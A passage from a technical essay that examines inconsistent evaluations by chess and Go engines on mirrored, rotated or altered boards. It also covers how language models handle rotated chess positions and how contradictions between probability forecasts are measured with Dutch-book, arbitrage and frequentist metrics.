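| Mirror | Lichess, no castling | 64.5% | 4.9% |
| Axis | Random | 95.4% | 9.7% |
| Axis | Lichess, no castling | 67.8% | 5.4% |

At depth 10, the order of moves causes nearly all the differences on random positions and about two thirds of those on positions from real games. At depth 20 it explains far fewer, partly because the standard is strict and a long search can turn any small remaining asymmetry into a difference of a few centipawns. When Martin and colleagues counted a difference as explained if it fell below 0.4 pawns, sorting the moves explained about half of the differences at depth 20.

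They call most of the remaining contradictions negligible. But 0.4 pawns is a generous allowance, judging by their own interviews. One player said that an advantage of 0.3 can be significant in quiet positions, and that 0.4 to 0.5 starts to be critical in the Grünfeld, a sharp opening.

Something other than the order of moves must therefore differ between the boards. Stockfish's table of stored results is a possible cause. Engines save positions they have examined under a numerical key calculated from where the pieces stand, and a mirrored position gets a different key. In *Position flipping*, another TalkChess thread, michiguel says a program will search a position and its mirror image identically only if the programmer switches the table off or flips the keys as well. Sorting the moves does neither, so the table could account for some of the remaining differences.

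The largest gaps come from checkmates. In more than 3% of the random positions and 0.4% of the Lichess positions, Stockfish found a forced mate on one board but not on the other. These cases distort the averages because the analysis converts a forced mate into a very large number. On random positions, the median gap fell from 0.10 pawns at depth 10 to zero at depth 20, while the mean rose from 3.2 to 3.7. Mismatched mates may also help explain why greater depth increased the mirror violations in the original collection, which included many checkmate problems and random positions, since a deeper search finds more mates and can find one on one board before the other.

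If there is a forced mate on one board, there is one on the other, so Stockfish is wrong when it finds only one of them. The mistake is often harmless, though, because a 15-pawn advantage for White and a forced mate for White both mean that White is winning. Sorting the moves brought the gap below 0.4 pawns in about 45% of these cases on random boards and 60% on Lichess boards. Martin and colleagues say they can't explain the rest, which make up about 2% of the random positions and 0.2% of the Lichess ones. Judging by a sample they checked by hand, most of these already had very high scores.

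### Stockfish on 400,000 positions from master games

Fluri and colleagues also tested Stockfish, with the same positions and checks as Leela. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the amount of search until Stockfish scored about 50% against Leela in matches of at least 1,000 games. Stockfish 15.1 needed about 81,000 nodes with its neural network and about 4.1 million with the experts' formula, which is weaker. (They give 1.4 million in a later passage.) They also ran the formula with only 81,000 nodes.

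They converted Stockfish's centipawns to Leela's scale from −1 to 1 because equal gaps in centipawns can mean very different things. Going from 200 to 600 makes a likely win likelier, while going from 200 to −200 turns a likely win into a likely loss. Méndez and colleagues had used their relative threshold to deal with the same problem.

| Check | Network, 81,000 nodes | Formula, 4.1 million nodes | Formula, 81,000 nodes |
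|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended move, gap > 0.05 | 25.6% | 17.0% | 23.2% |
| Recommended move, gap > 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Side swap, gap > 0.05 | 25.0% | 16.4% | 25.8% |
| Side swap, gap > 0.5 | 0.9% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Forced move, gap > 0.05 | 11.1% | 15.6% | 25.0% |
| Forced move, gap > 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Board transformation, gap > 0.05 | 7.5% | 3.7% | 25.9% |
| Board transformation, gap > 0.5 | 1.8% | 0.4% | 6.9% |

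These rates are much higher than Leela's, which were below 0.1% for gaps above 0.5 on every check, but the two engines use the scale differently. Leela gives a position 1 or −1 only if it finds a forced checkmate, whereas Stockfish reports a 100% chance of winning as soon as the advantage is large enough. Stockfish's evaluations are therefore closer to the ends of the scale, and a small change in its evaluation of a position produces a larger gap. Fluri and colleagues say that this inflates Stockfish's gaps to some extent, and take the large ones as a sign that its conversion from centipawns to winning chances is poorly calibrated. The side-swap results are also hard to compare because much of Leela's consistency on that check comes from its design.

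Even with an inflated scale, the results limit what the replication can show. Every test except the board transformations used positions from master games, and the engine was as strong as a version of Leela that beats any human. Swapping the sides produced a gap above 0.5 in about 3,600 of the 400,000 positions. Martin and colleagues are right that realistic positions and deep searches make contradictions much rarer, but contradictions still occur in realistic positions when the search is short.

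### "A feature, not a bug"

Martin and colleagues conclude that the contradictions are a feature of how modern engines explore positions. Programmers have long used a similar rule. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, a static evaluation without bugs should give a position and its color-flipped copy the same score, but a search need not, because small differences in move order can grow. A programmer should still investigate, according to the wiki, if one of the two positions takes vastly longer to solve.

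Mirror tests find real bugs in static evaluations. In tissatussa's thread, a programmer working on the engine Komodo described one involving a queen, a bishop and a rook lined up behind a pawn. Depending on the board's orientation, the code either found the queen first and counted its attack through the pawn, or found the rook first and didn't. He fixed it, but noted that such repairs rarely make an engine much stronger. When a Stockfish developer was about to delete the program's flipping function because he had never found a use for it, michiguel replied that flipping positions had helped catch bugs early.

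If a fault is a line of code that does something its programmer didn't intend, the experiment with sorted moves is fairly strong evidence that Stockfish's contradictions at depth 10 aren't faults. The evidence is weaker at depth 20, because half of the differences remain even with an allowance of 0.4 pawns. Nobody has shown whether a bug or something else causes these.

If a fault is a wrong answer, Stockfish's contradictions are faults, even though their cause is harmless. The rules are symmetric, so the player's true advantage in the position from Carlsen's game cannot depend on which end of the board a program scans first. The two evaluations differ by 1.51 pawns, so at least one of them is wrong by 0.75 pawns or more. Martin and colleagues write that depth 10 may lead to "false violations", but a violation would be false only if neither evaluation were wrong.

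The best defense of these contradictions is that an engine only has to give a good evaluation once the search is complete, not at every depth. This is fair for an evaluation at depth 10, which nobody uses. But a search in a complicated position is never complete. Players stop it at some point, which they say may be depth 18 or 25, and use the evaluation it has reached. Acher, one of the four researchers, seems to recognize this problem. In *Metamorphic Testing, Reproducibility, and a Curious Chess Engine Mystery*, he says of the pair of evaluations at depth 20, "This shouldn't happen." He recommends relations that take depth into account, and expects them to be more useful for engines that search little, such as chess-playing language models.

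Martin and colleagues say that a patch could make the order of moves the same on both boards, but they advise against it because it would slow Stockfish down without making it play better. Acher adds that it would complicate the code. Neither gives a figure for the slowdown, but Stockfish would have to do the extra work at each of the huge number of positions it examines.

A better reason to leave the code alone is that making the move order consistent can hide errors. The order imposed in the experiment was as arbitrary as the original one. If Stockfish misses a winning move because it comes late in the list, a patch that puts the move equally late on the mirrored board makes Stockfish miss it there too. The two evaluations would then agree, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

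## Do the contradictions come from the trained network or from the search?

A tester can tell whether contradictions come from the network or the search by running the same engine with different amounts of search. It is fairly clear that Leela's network often produces contradictions and that its search slowly removes most of them. Stockfish's search, by contrast, creates many contradictions of its own.

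### Leela with more search and with less

Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check on Leela with search budgets from one node to 3,200. With one node, Leela does no search. It evaluates only the current position and plays the move its network rates most likely to be best.

| Gap | 1 node | 100 nodes | 400 nodes | 3,200 nodes | Reduction from 400 to 3,200 | Extra search for a further tenfold reduction |
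|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| > 0.05 | 53.9% | 31.5% | 19.5% | 6.5% | 3 times | 78 times the nodes |
| > 0.1 | 32.9% | 7.7% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 5.2 times | 18 times the nodes |
| > 0.25 | 11.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 6.6 times | 13 times the nodes |

Gaps above 0.5 occurred in 3.2% of positions without search and 0.03% with 400 nodes. On this check, the network alone therefore produces gaps this large about a hundred times as often as the standard engine.

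The last column is an extrapolation. If you plot the violation rate against the number of nodes *N*, with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lie close to a straight line, so the rate is roughly proportional to *N*^(−*b*), where *b* is the steepness of the line. For gaps above 0.1, using eight times the nodes cut the rate by a factor of 5.2, so *b* = log 5.2 / log 8, or about 0.79. A tenfold reduction then takes 10^(1/*b*), or about 18, times the nodes. Leela would need roughly 58,000 nodes to cut the rate of these gaps from 0.5% to 0.05%, and about a million to reach 0.005%. On such a line the rate never reaches zero, and each further tenfold reduction takes about 18 times more nodes.

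These estimates are rough. The rates for gaps above 0.25 have only one significant digit, so the true multiplier could be anywhere from 8 to 27. For gaps above 0.05, the rate fell faster after 400 nodes than before, so 78 may be too pessimistic.

Contradictions between rotated boards seem to disappear even more slowly as the search grows. Fluri and colleagues tested random pawnless boards at 400 and 1,600 nodes. Gaps above 0.05 fell from 20.2% to 15.0%, and gaps above 0.25 from 0.6% to 0.4%. With the same fourfold increase, recommended-move gaps above 0.05 fell from 19.5% to 10.5%, and those above 0.25 from 0.2% to 0.06%. Two node counts are too few to fit a reliable line, and the comparison assumes that both rotation tests counted gaps the same way. Still, there is good reason to expect the difference, because a search compares a position with the positions that can follow it and never with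 its own rotation.

### What the recommended-move check tests

The recommended-move check is a version of a rule named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, who studied how to make decisions in sequence. The rule says that the value of a position must equal the value of the best position the player can reach from it. On Leela's scale,

V(s) = maxₐ [−V(sₐ)],

where *s* is a position and *s*ₐ is the position after move *a*. The minus sign converts the opponent's evaluation into the player's. An evaluator is Bellman-consistent if it agrees with its own one-step look-ahead in this way.

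The full rule is much harder to satisfy than a mirror test, which an engine can always pass by scoring every position as a draw. Suppose an evaluator scores every finished game correctly and satisfies the full rule everywhere. One move before the end, its evaluation is the maximum of correct values, so it is also correct. The same argument applies two moves before the end, and so on back to the opening, so the evaluator would play perfectly.

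The recommended-move check is weaker because it covers only the move the engine chose. Leela passes even if it misses a winning move, as long as it rates its chosen move the same before and after playing it.

Small gaps can also add up. If every position satisfies the rule to within ε, and the game must end within *n* half-moves, the evaluation can be wrong by as much as *n*ε. With a gap of 0.05 at each step and 40 half-moves left, the error could be 2, the full width of the scale, so the engine could in principle evaluate a lost position as won.

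A network without search can break the rule even when its estimates are the best it could make. For example, a position might have two sensible moves, one winning and one losing, and the network might detect that one of them wins but be unable to identify which. Its best estimate is then 1 for the position and 0 after either move. The gap of 1 still proves an error, because the position after each move is actually either won or lost. But the error comes from a lack of calculation, and a short search would remove it.

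If this were the main cause, the engine would usually rate a position higher before its recommended move than after it. Leela did so with its blunder Re8, when its estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to 0%. Fluri and colleagues report only the sizes of the gaps between ratings, so their figures don't establish whether the pattern is general. This explanation can't account for contradictions between rotated boards, because both boards contain the same information and so have the same best estimate.

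### How good is a network without search?

The solved endings show how many real mistakes a network makes on its own. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) tested both engines without search on about 18.4 million won and drawn positions with three to five pieces. Like Haque and colleagues, they counted the moves that made the result worse. They left out lost positions because no move can make those worse.

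Leela's network made a mistake in 1.32% of the won positions and 1.07% of the drawn ones. Stockfish's rates were 1.47% and 1.67%, but these are harder to interpret. Its network scores positions but doesn't pick moves, so to choose a move Stockfish has to compare at least the positions one move ahead. Sadmine and colleagues also set it to a rating of 2850, which Stockfish reaches by deliberately choosing some weaker moves.

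They then let both engines search up to 400 nodes in four of the endings and found far fewer mistakes. On the positions with three or four pieces, Leela's network without search made about one mistake per 115 positions. Haque and colleagues had found one per 29,000 when an older Leela searched 400 nodes. The two studies used different versions of Leela and different selections of endings, so the ratio of 250 is only a rough guide to the effect of search, but it is in line with the hundredfold drop in large recommended-move gaps.

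Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, measured how much search adds to playing strength. They held a tournament that included three versions each of Leela and AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose design Leela follows. The first version played the move its network rated most likely to be best, the second used the network to evaluate every position one move ahead, and the third searched with 400 simulations, which are comparable to nodes.

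| Program | Network picks the move | Network evaluates one move ahead | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Leela's rating is 566 points higher with search than when it picks a move without searching. Under the standard rating formula, the version with search should score about 96% against the version without it.

Ruoss and colleagues also trained their own network, with 270 million parameters, to predict Stockfish's evaluations of moves. They gave it 15.3 billion examples from 10 million games. Without search, it scored 2299 in the tournament, about 400 points below the Stockfish it had learned from. Against people in fast games on Lichess, the same network reached 2895, which is grandmaster level. (The two ratings come from different groups of opponents and can't be compared directly.)

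Leela's network picked moves about as well as this one in the tournament. Fluri and colleagues tested a different Leela network, but if the two are similar, a network can play fast games at about grandmaster strength even though its evaluations contradict each other by more than 0.5 in one position out of 31.

A network can also pass the consistency checks without making progress toward a win. When Stockfish finds a forced mate, Ruoss and colleagues record the position as a 100% win, however long the mate takes, and their network learned to do the same. In one game, a smaller version with 9 million parameters could have forced mate in three moves but chose a mate in five, because both moves fell into its highest category. On the next move, such a network might start a different winning plan, so it could end up drawing or even losing a game it had all but won. As long as it keeps the win and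 assigns 100% to every such position, it is perfectly Bellman-consistent and would pass the recommended-move check. Ruoss and colleagues worked around the problem by letting Stockfish choose the move when the network's top five moves all scored above 99%.

"Without search" may also be a little misleading, because some look-ahead takes place inside a single pass through the network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found that Leela's network represents future moves, and that in some positions its answer depends heavily on them. The version they studied had also learned from the searches of an earlier Leela. A contradiction at one node comes from the network in the sense that nothing else was running, but those earlier searches partly shaped the network's behaviour.

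### Language models on rotated boards

Language models have no built-in chess search, but they also evaluate rotated boards inconsistently. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six models to evaluate chess positions and transformed copies of them. Rotating pawnless boards by 180 degrees changed GPT-5.1's evaluations by an average of 25 pawns and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 6. A few answers that used a huge number to indicate a forced win could account for much of GPT-5.1's average.

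This preprint should be read with some care because its introduction describes a human drawing against Stockfish in the Top Chess Engine Championship, a competition between programs, and it gives the depth of its reference Stockfish as 10 in one place and 20 in another. The models also weren't superhuman at chess. Even the most accurate, Claude Sonnet 4.5, differed from Stockfish by 3.3 pawns on average.

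Song and colleagues call GPT-5.1 a "brittle specialist" because it ranked second in accuracy and second to last in stability. But its low stability rank comes entirely from the rotations. Averaged over the tests with swapped colors, left-right reflections and different notations, GPT-5.1 had the smallest gap of the six models, about 1.5 pawns. For the remaining test, they chose pairs of positions one move apart that Stockfish scores very differently, so a gap there isn't an error. The results are better evidence of a weakness with rotated boards than of general inconsistency.

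### Meaningless stones in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. Late in a game, some stones make no difference, such as one placed deep inside territory the opponent has secured. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added such stones to positions and checked whether Go programs still gave sensible answers.

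They took positions from 99 games and added either one stone or one of each color. They counted a stone as meaningless if playing it instead of passing changed the chance of winning by no more than ten percentage points, as estimated by KataGo, the strongest program they tested, with 800 simulations. Whether the two boards are equivalent therefore depends on an engine's estimate, whereas the rules of chess guarantee that a mirrored position is equivalent. Three amateur players also checked a sample of 100 altered boards. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 of them, and accepted the rest after longer thought.

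Lan and colleagues looked for altered positions where the program's estimate of the winning chances was wrong by at least 50 percentage points, or where it chose a move that lowered its winning chances by at least 50 points. KataGo's network without search misjudged at least one altered position in 99% of the games when they added one stone, and in all of the games when they could add two.

They then gave KataGo more search on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, had played against itself:

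| Simulations | Misjudged position, up to two stones | Losing move, one stone | Losing move, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 21% | 68% |

(The paper's abstract gives 58% as the figure for losing moves, but in the detailed results it is the figure for misjudged positions.)

These percentages are shares of games, and a game counts if a single altered position fooled KataGo. Each game had about 600,000 possible altered boards on average, so the percentages are a poor measure of how often KataGo would go wrong by chance. The number of queries needed to find a failure shows the benefit of search more clearly. To find a misjudged position, Lan and colleagues had to query KataGo about 1,000 times per game without search and about 76,000 times with 50 simulations.

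A very small search made KataGo slightly worse at choosing moves. By adding one stone, Lan and colleagues could get it to play a losing move in 84% of the games without search and in all of them with five simulations. They conclude that a few simulations are not enough to recover from a bad answer by the network.

In one of their examples, Black can capture a large group of white stones by playing at E1. After the researchers add two meaningless stones, KataGo instead plays at E11 to save four black stones. Its network gave E1 such a low probability that 50 simulations did not reveal how good the move was. Leela probably missed the mate after Re8 for the same reason. Both programs use the network to guide the search, so the search is least likely to correct the network's most confident mistakes.

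A stronger program wasn't always more robust. With 800 simulations each, KataGo beats Leela Zero, a Go program from which Leela Chess Zero descends, in more than 99% of games. But when Lan and colleagues looked for errors of at least 70 percentage points in the networks' estimates, they found them in 94% of games for KataGo and 84% for Leela Zero. KataGo did better on the choice of moves, with errors in 82% of games compared with 93% for Leela Zero.

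They also tried a smaller game called NoGo, which has no human experts. In 10 of 20 games, they found an altered position in which the network made a bad mistake that a much weaker program could recognize. That program had lost all 1,000 of its games against the network.

### Where Stockfish's contradictions begin

Stockfish can evaluate positions with either its network or the experts' formula, so a tester can change the evaluation without changing the search. In Fluri and colleagues' tests with 81,000 nodes, swapping the two sides produced a gap above 0.05 in about a quarter of positions, whichever evaluation Stockfish used.

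The network can't have caused the contradictions in the formula version. The formula probably didn't either, since users who compared static evaluations in Stockfish 8 found exactly the same score for both colors. The search is therefore the likely cause. Martin and colleagues also traced most differences at depth 10 to the search, specifically to the order of moves. The network version may have other errors, but the search alone is enough to produce a contradiction rate this high.

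The result was very different on rotated pawnless boards, where the formula version had gaps above 0.05 on 25.9% of boards and the network version on only 7.5%. Here the evaluation clearly matters, and the trained one is more consistent. A likely reason is that the experts' formula scores pieces partly by which squares they stand on, so rotating the board by 90 degrees can change a piece's score.

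The formula version had far fewer gaps on rotated boards, and somewhat fewer with swapped sides, when it searched about 50 times as many nodes. Fluri and colleagues take this as slight evidence that the amount of search matters more for consistency than a well-trained evaluation. For Stockfish, that seems right for swapped sides but is less convincing for rotated boards, where replacing the formula with the network removed most of the gaps without extra nodes.

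### Ways to build the symmetry in

If a network gives different answers for a board and its rotation, its builders can train it on both. This adds no computation when the engine plays, but it takes training time, and the network learns the symmetry only approximately. Training on more varied boards doesn't necessarily make a network weaker. Ruoss and colleagues trained one small network on positions as often as they occur in games, and another on each distinct position equally often. The first solved 49.9% of chess puzzles and the second 83.3%. Training on rotated boards is less certain to help, though, because they almost never occur in games.

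Developers can also design the network so that rotating the input can't change the evaluation. This suits Go better than chess, because pawns move in only one direction. A chess network with full rotational symmetry would be useful only for positions without pawns. The design might also make the network weaker. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe, 2024) found that a chess transformer's performance depends heavily on how it represents the relations between squares, and a symmetric design restricts that representation.

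A third option is to leave the network as it is, evaluate the board in every orientation and average the results. KataGo can do this with the eight rotations and reflections of a Go board. Averaging makes the answers agree and also makes them more accurate. Suppose a network gives two equivalent boards the evaluations *a* and *b*, and the true value is *v*. Then

[(a − v)² + (b − v)²] / 2 − [(a + b)/2 − v]² = (a − b)² / 4.

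The left side is how much averaging reduces the mean squared error, and the right side is never negative. For a gap of 0.5, the reduction is 0.0625, whatever the true value is.

Lan and colleagues tested a related form of averaging. They had noticed that KataGo's network relies too much on which stone was played last, so they gave it the same position twice, with the recent moves in a different order, and averaged the probabilities it gave each move. The share of games in which they could make it choose a losing move fell from 84% to 58% with one stone, and from 100% to 89% with up to two. Averaging these two passes through the network worked better on this test than using 25 simulations, which gave 79% and 100%.

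Averaging over eight orientations slows the search because it requires eight passes per position, so an engine would search only 400 nodes in the time it would otherwise take to search 3,200. On Fluri and colleagues' figures, that would multiply Leela's recommended-move violations by 3 to 6.6. If ten times the search is worth about 300 rating points, as the published estimate for Leela suggests, the engine would also lose about 270 points. Better evaluations would offset some of this. Most chess positions allow only the left-right reflection, and only after castling is no longer possible, so averaging would take two passes and lower the rating by about 90 points. Stockfish might lose more rating points because it depends on speed. It examined 50 million positions per second with its network, according to cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021).

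The method that needs the least computation is to turn every board to one standard orientation before it enters the network. This takes a single pass and guarantees that equivalent boards get the same evaluation. But it doesn't improve the evaluation and, like a fixed move order in Stockfish, it can hide an error by repeating it on every equivalent board.

Leela uses this method for the two colors, as Jenner and colleagues confirm, and this explains most of its low violation rate for swapped sides. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, the program also stores the board as "own" and "opponent" pieces rather than white and black ones. If Leela builds its list of moves from this board, a position and its side-swapped twin produce the same list in the same order. Leela would then avoid Stockfish's problem with move order.

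The method doesn't explain the 0.4% of side swaps that still produce a gap above 0.05. One possible cause is an input marker that shows whether Black is to move. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a chess network whose input scheme closely follows Leela's. It lists this marker among several extra inputs and reports that early experiments didn't show that these inputs affect performance. The marker could still change an evaluation slightly, and a slight change can lead the search to explore different moves. A tester could check this by setting the marker to the same value for both boards and rerunning the 400,000 side-swap tests.

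## How is a contradiction between probabilities measured?

The chess checks compare evaluations that should be equal, so the size of a contradiction is the difference between them. Contradictions between forecasts are harder to measure because some rules of probability relate three or four forecasts at once, and a gap of ten percentage points may matter more between 1% and 11% than between 50% and 60%. Fluri and colleagues used a separate formula for each rule, which left no principled way to add up the results. Researchers have since proposed measures that work for every rule, but they rank the same contradictions differently.

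### Ten rules

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) tests forecasters on ten rules. In the table, P, Q and R are events, F(P) is the forecast for P, and F(Q | P) is the forecast for Q given that P happens.

| Rule | What the forecasts must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 |
| Paraphrase (P and Q mean the same) | F(P) = F(Q) |
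| Consequence (P implies Q) | F(P) ≤ F(Q) |
| And-or | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) |
| And | max(F(P) + F(Q) − 1, 0) ≤ F(P and Q) ≤ min(F(P), F(Q)) |
| Or | max(F(P), F(Q)) ≤ F(P or Q) ≤ min(1, F(P) + F(Q)) |
| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q and not P) |
| Conditional | F(P) F(Q \| P) = F(P and Q) |
| Double conditional | F(P) F(Q \| P) F(R \| P and Q) = F(P and Q and R) |
| Expected evidence | F(P) = F(P \| Q) F(Q) + F(P \| not Q) (1 − F(Q)) |

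The World Cup example is a case of the consequence rule. The and-or rule holds because adding F(P) and F(Q) double-counts the cases where both P and Q happen. The "but" rule avoids the double counting by adding to P only the cases where Q happens without P.

The lower limit in the "and" rule is less obvious. If P has an 80% chance and Q a 70% chance, P has a 20% chance of failing and Q a 30% chance. The chance that at least one fails is therefore at most 50%, so the chance that both happen is at least 50%.

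Under the expected evidence rule, today's forecast must equal the average of the forecasts one would give after learning the answer to another question, weighted by the probability of each answer. In one example from Paleka and colleagues, the first question is whether the space industry's annual revenue will exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and the second is whether the Democrats will win the US House of Representatives in 2026. Suppose a forecaster gives the Democrats a 60% chance, and gives the revenue target a 10% chance if they win and 5% if they don't. Its forecast for the revenue target must then be 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 5%, or 8%.

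### Bets at the forecaster's own prices

Suppose a forecaster has to accept bets at its own probabilities. A ticket that pays $1 if P happens costs F(P) dollars, where F(P) is the forecaster's probability for P, and a trader may buy or sell as many tickets as they like. If the forecaster gives P 50% and its negation 60%, the trader sells one ticket on each and collects $1.10. Exactly one ticket wins, so the trader pays out $1 and keeps 10 cents. If the forecasts are 89% and 1%, the trader buys both tickets for 90 cents and collects $1. Each pair of bets is a Dutch book, a set of bets that makes money whatever happens.

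The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that the philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned only in passing the danger of a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved the general result in 1937. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains that a Dutch book against a finite list of forecasts exists exactly when no single probability distribution could have produced all of them. Forecasts that come from a single distribution are called coherent.

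Half of the theorem is easy to prove. If the forecasts come from one distribution, each ticket's price equals its average payout under that distribution. Any combination of bets then has an average profit of zero, so it can't make a profit in every outcome.

A list of *n* forecasts can be treated as a point in *n*-dimensional space. Each possible outcome is also a point, with a 1 for every event that happens and a 0 for every event that doesn't. The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of these outcome points. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) calls the shape they fill the coherent polytope. For an event and its negation, the outcome points are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the shape is the line segment between them. If the forecasts lie outside the shape, some flat surface separates them from it, and the coefficients of that surface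 give the amount the trader should bet on each event.

The theorem covers every possible contradiction among the forecasts, whereas a list of rules can miss some. Suppose a forecaster gives each of three events a 50% chance and gives any two of them a 0% chance of happening together. The ten rules, applied directly to these events, may not detect the contradiction. But the probabilities of events that exclude one another can't add up to more than 100%, and these add up to 150%. A trader can sell a ticket on each event for $1.50 in total and get tickets on the three pairs for nothing. If one event happens, the trader pays out $1 and keeps 50 cents. If two happen, the trader pays out $2 but collects $1 on their pair, so the profit is the same. If none or all three happen, the profit is $1.50.

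### Why a yes-or-no answer isn't enough

De Finetti's theorem divides forecasters into coherent and incoherent. Almost every real forecaster is incoherent, so this division doesn't separate the slightly noisy ones from the hopeless ones. If someone rounds three equal chances to 33% each, the total is 99%, and a trader can buy a $1 ticket on each outcome for 99 cents and make a cent. Paleka and colleagues describe an election model that gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next. A Dutch book exists against these two numbers, but that is not a good reason to discard the model.

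The trader's profit in dollars grows with the size of the bets, so it doesn't measure the contradiction either. The 10-cent profit from forecasts of 50% and 60% becomes $100,000 if the trader sells a million tickets on each. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a paper on whether language models can reason by Bayes' rule, therefore uses Dutch books only as a yes-or-no test.

The trader's profit can measure a contradiction only if larger bets can't increase it without limit. Paleka and colleagues prevent this by letting the price move as the trader bets. Others keep the price fixed and divide the profit by the size of the bets.

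### The arbitrage metric

A logarithmic market maker, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2002, is a trading program that adjusts its price after every trade. If a trader moves the price of an event from *p*₀ to *p*, the trader's profit in dollars is

ln *p* − ln *p*₀ if the event happens, and

ln(1 − *p*) − ln(1 − *p*₀) if it doesn't.

For example, a trader who moves the price from 0.5 to 0.6 gains 18 cents if the event happens and loses 22 cents if it doesn't. These amounts are also the change in the logarithmic score when a forecaster replaces 50% with 60%. (They assume that the market maker has a subsidy of $1. A larger subsidy multiplies every profit by the same factor.)

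The arbitrage metric is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee when the market maker starts from the forecaster's probabilities. For the negation rule, let *a* be the forecast for P and *b* the forecast for "not P". The trader moves the two prices to a consistent pair, *p* and 1 − *p*. Adding up the profits in the two markets gives

2 ln *p* − ln *a* − ln(1 − *b*) if P happens, and

2 ln(1 − *p*) − ln(1 − *a*) − ln *b* if it doesn't.

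Raising *p* increases the first profit and reduces the second. The smaller of the two is therefore largest when they are equal, which happens when

*p* / (1 − *p*) = √[ *a*(1 − *b*) / ((1 − *a*)*b*) ].

The left side is the odds of P at the trader's price. The right side is the geometric mean of two other odds for P, one from the forecast *a* and one from 1 − *b*, the probability that the forecast for "not P" implies. To simplify, let

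*S* = √(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*).

Then *p* = √(*a*(1 − *b*)) / *S*. If P happens, the profit is 2 ln *p* − ln(*a*(1 − *b*)) = −2 ln *S*. The profit is the same if P doesn't happen, so the arbitrage metric for negation is −2 ln *S*.

For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, *S* is √0.2 + √0.3, or about 0.9949, and the guaranteed profit is about 0.010, or one cent. The trader moves the price of P to 0.449. The profit is an improvement in the logarithmic score, so a forecaster that changed its answers to 0.449 and 0.551 would score better by 0.010 in total, whether or not P happened. Similarly, repairing the World Cup forecasts improved the Brier score in every case.

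This measure gives small contradictions very low scores. Near 50%, a gap ten times smaller gives a profit about a hundred times smaller, and forecasts of 50% and 51% give a profit of only 0.0001. Paleka and colleagues count a violation when the profit reaches 0.01. They chose this threshold to match forecasts that give the Republicans and Democrats a combined 110% chance of winning the US presidency.

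The formula for two paraphrases is the same, with the second forecast in place of 1 − *b*. The threshold allows much smaller differences near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 46% and 54% for the same event score 0.006 and pass, while forecasts of 3% and 7.5% score 0.011 and fail, even though they are closer together.

The conditional rule involves three forecasts, and a bet on Q given P is void if P doesn't happen, but the formula is the same as for paraphrases. It compares the forecast for "P and Q" with the product F(P) F(Q | P), as if these were two answers to the same question. If a forecaster gives P 50%, Q given P 60%, and "P and Q" 40%, the product is 30% and the metric is about 0.011. For most of the other rules the algebra is unwieldy, so Paleka and colleagues have a computer gradually adjust the prices, keeping the trader's profit equal in every outcome, until the prices are consistent.

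### The frequentist metric

Paleka and colleagues' other measure tests whether ordinary sampling noise could explain a contradiction. Suppose a forecaster simulates the future 400 times and reports how often each event happens. An event with a 50% chance will happen in about 200 runs, give or take 10, and an event with a 1% chance will happen in about 4 runs, give or take 2. The forecaster's answers are therefore noisier near 50% than near 0% or 100%.

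With *n* simulations, a forecast for an event of probability *p* has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If the errors in the two forecasts are independent, their variances add up, so the sum of the forecasts for P and "not P" has a standard deviation of

√[ (*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)) / *n* ].

The frequentist metric divides the size of the contradiction by this standard deviation, leaving out *n*:

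|*a* + *b* − 1| / √[ *a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*) + 0.001 ].

The 0.001 prevents division by zero when a forecaster is certain. For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, the metric is 0.143. Multiplying by √400, or 20, converts this to 2.9 standard deviations. Paleka and colleagues count anything above 2.58 standard deviations, or 0.129 on the metric, as a violation. A forecaster with purely random errors would exceed this threshold about 1% of the time.

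When a rule multiplies forecasts, the formula has to account for how an error in one forecast affects the product. In the conditional rule, an error in F(P) changes the product F(P) F(Q | P) by that error times F(Q | P). The formula weights each forecast's variance accordingly and ignores the product of the two errors, which is much smaller.

The standard deviations describe an imaginary forecaster, so they don't show how likely a real one was to contradict itself by chance. Paleka and colleagues chose 400 simulations so that the threshold would roughly match the one for arbitrage, and they left measuring each forecaster's own noise to future work. If a language model gives the same two answers every time, it has no noise, so chance can't explain even a small contradiction. A real model's errors on related questions may also not be independent.

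### Profit per unit staked

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, keep the prices fixed and limit the total size of the bets. They list every outcome that the events can distinguish. Let *M*ᵢⱼ be 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it doesn't, let *p*ᵢ be the forecast for event *i*, and let *b*ᵢ be the number of $1 tickets on it that the trader buys. A negative *b*ᵢ means that the trader sells. The profit in outcome *j* is

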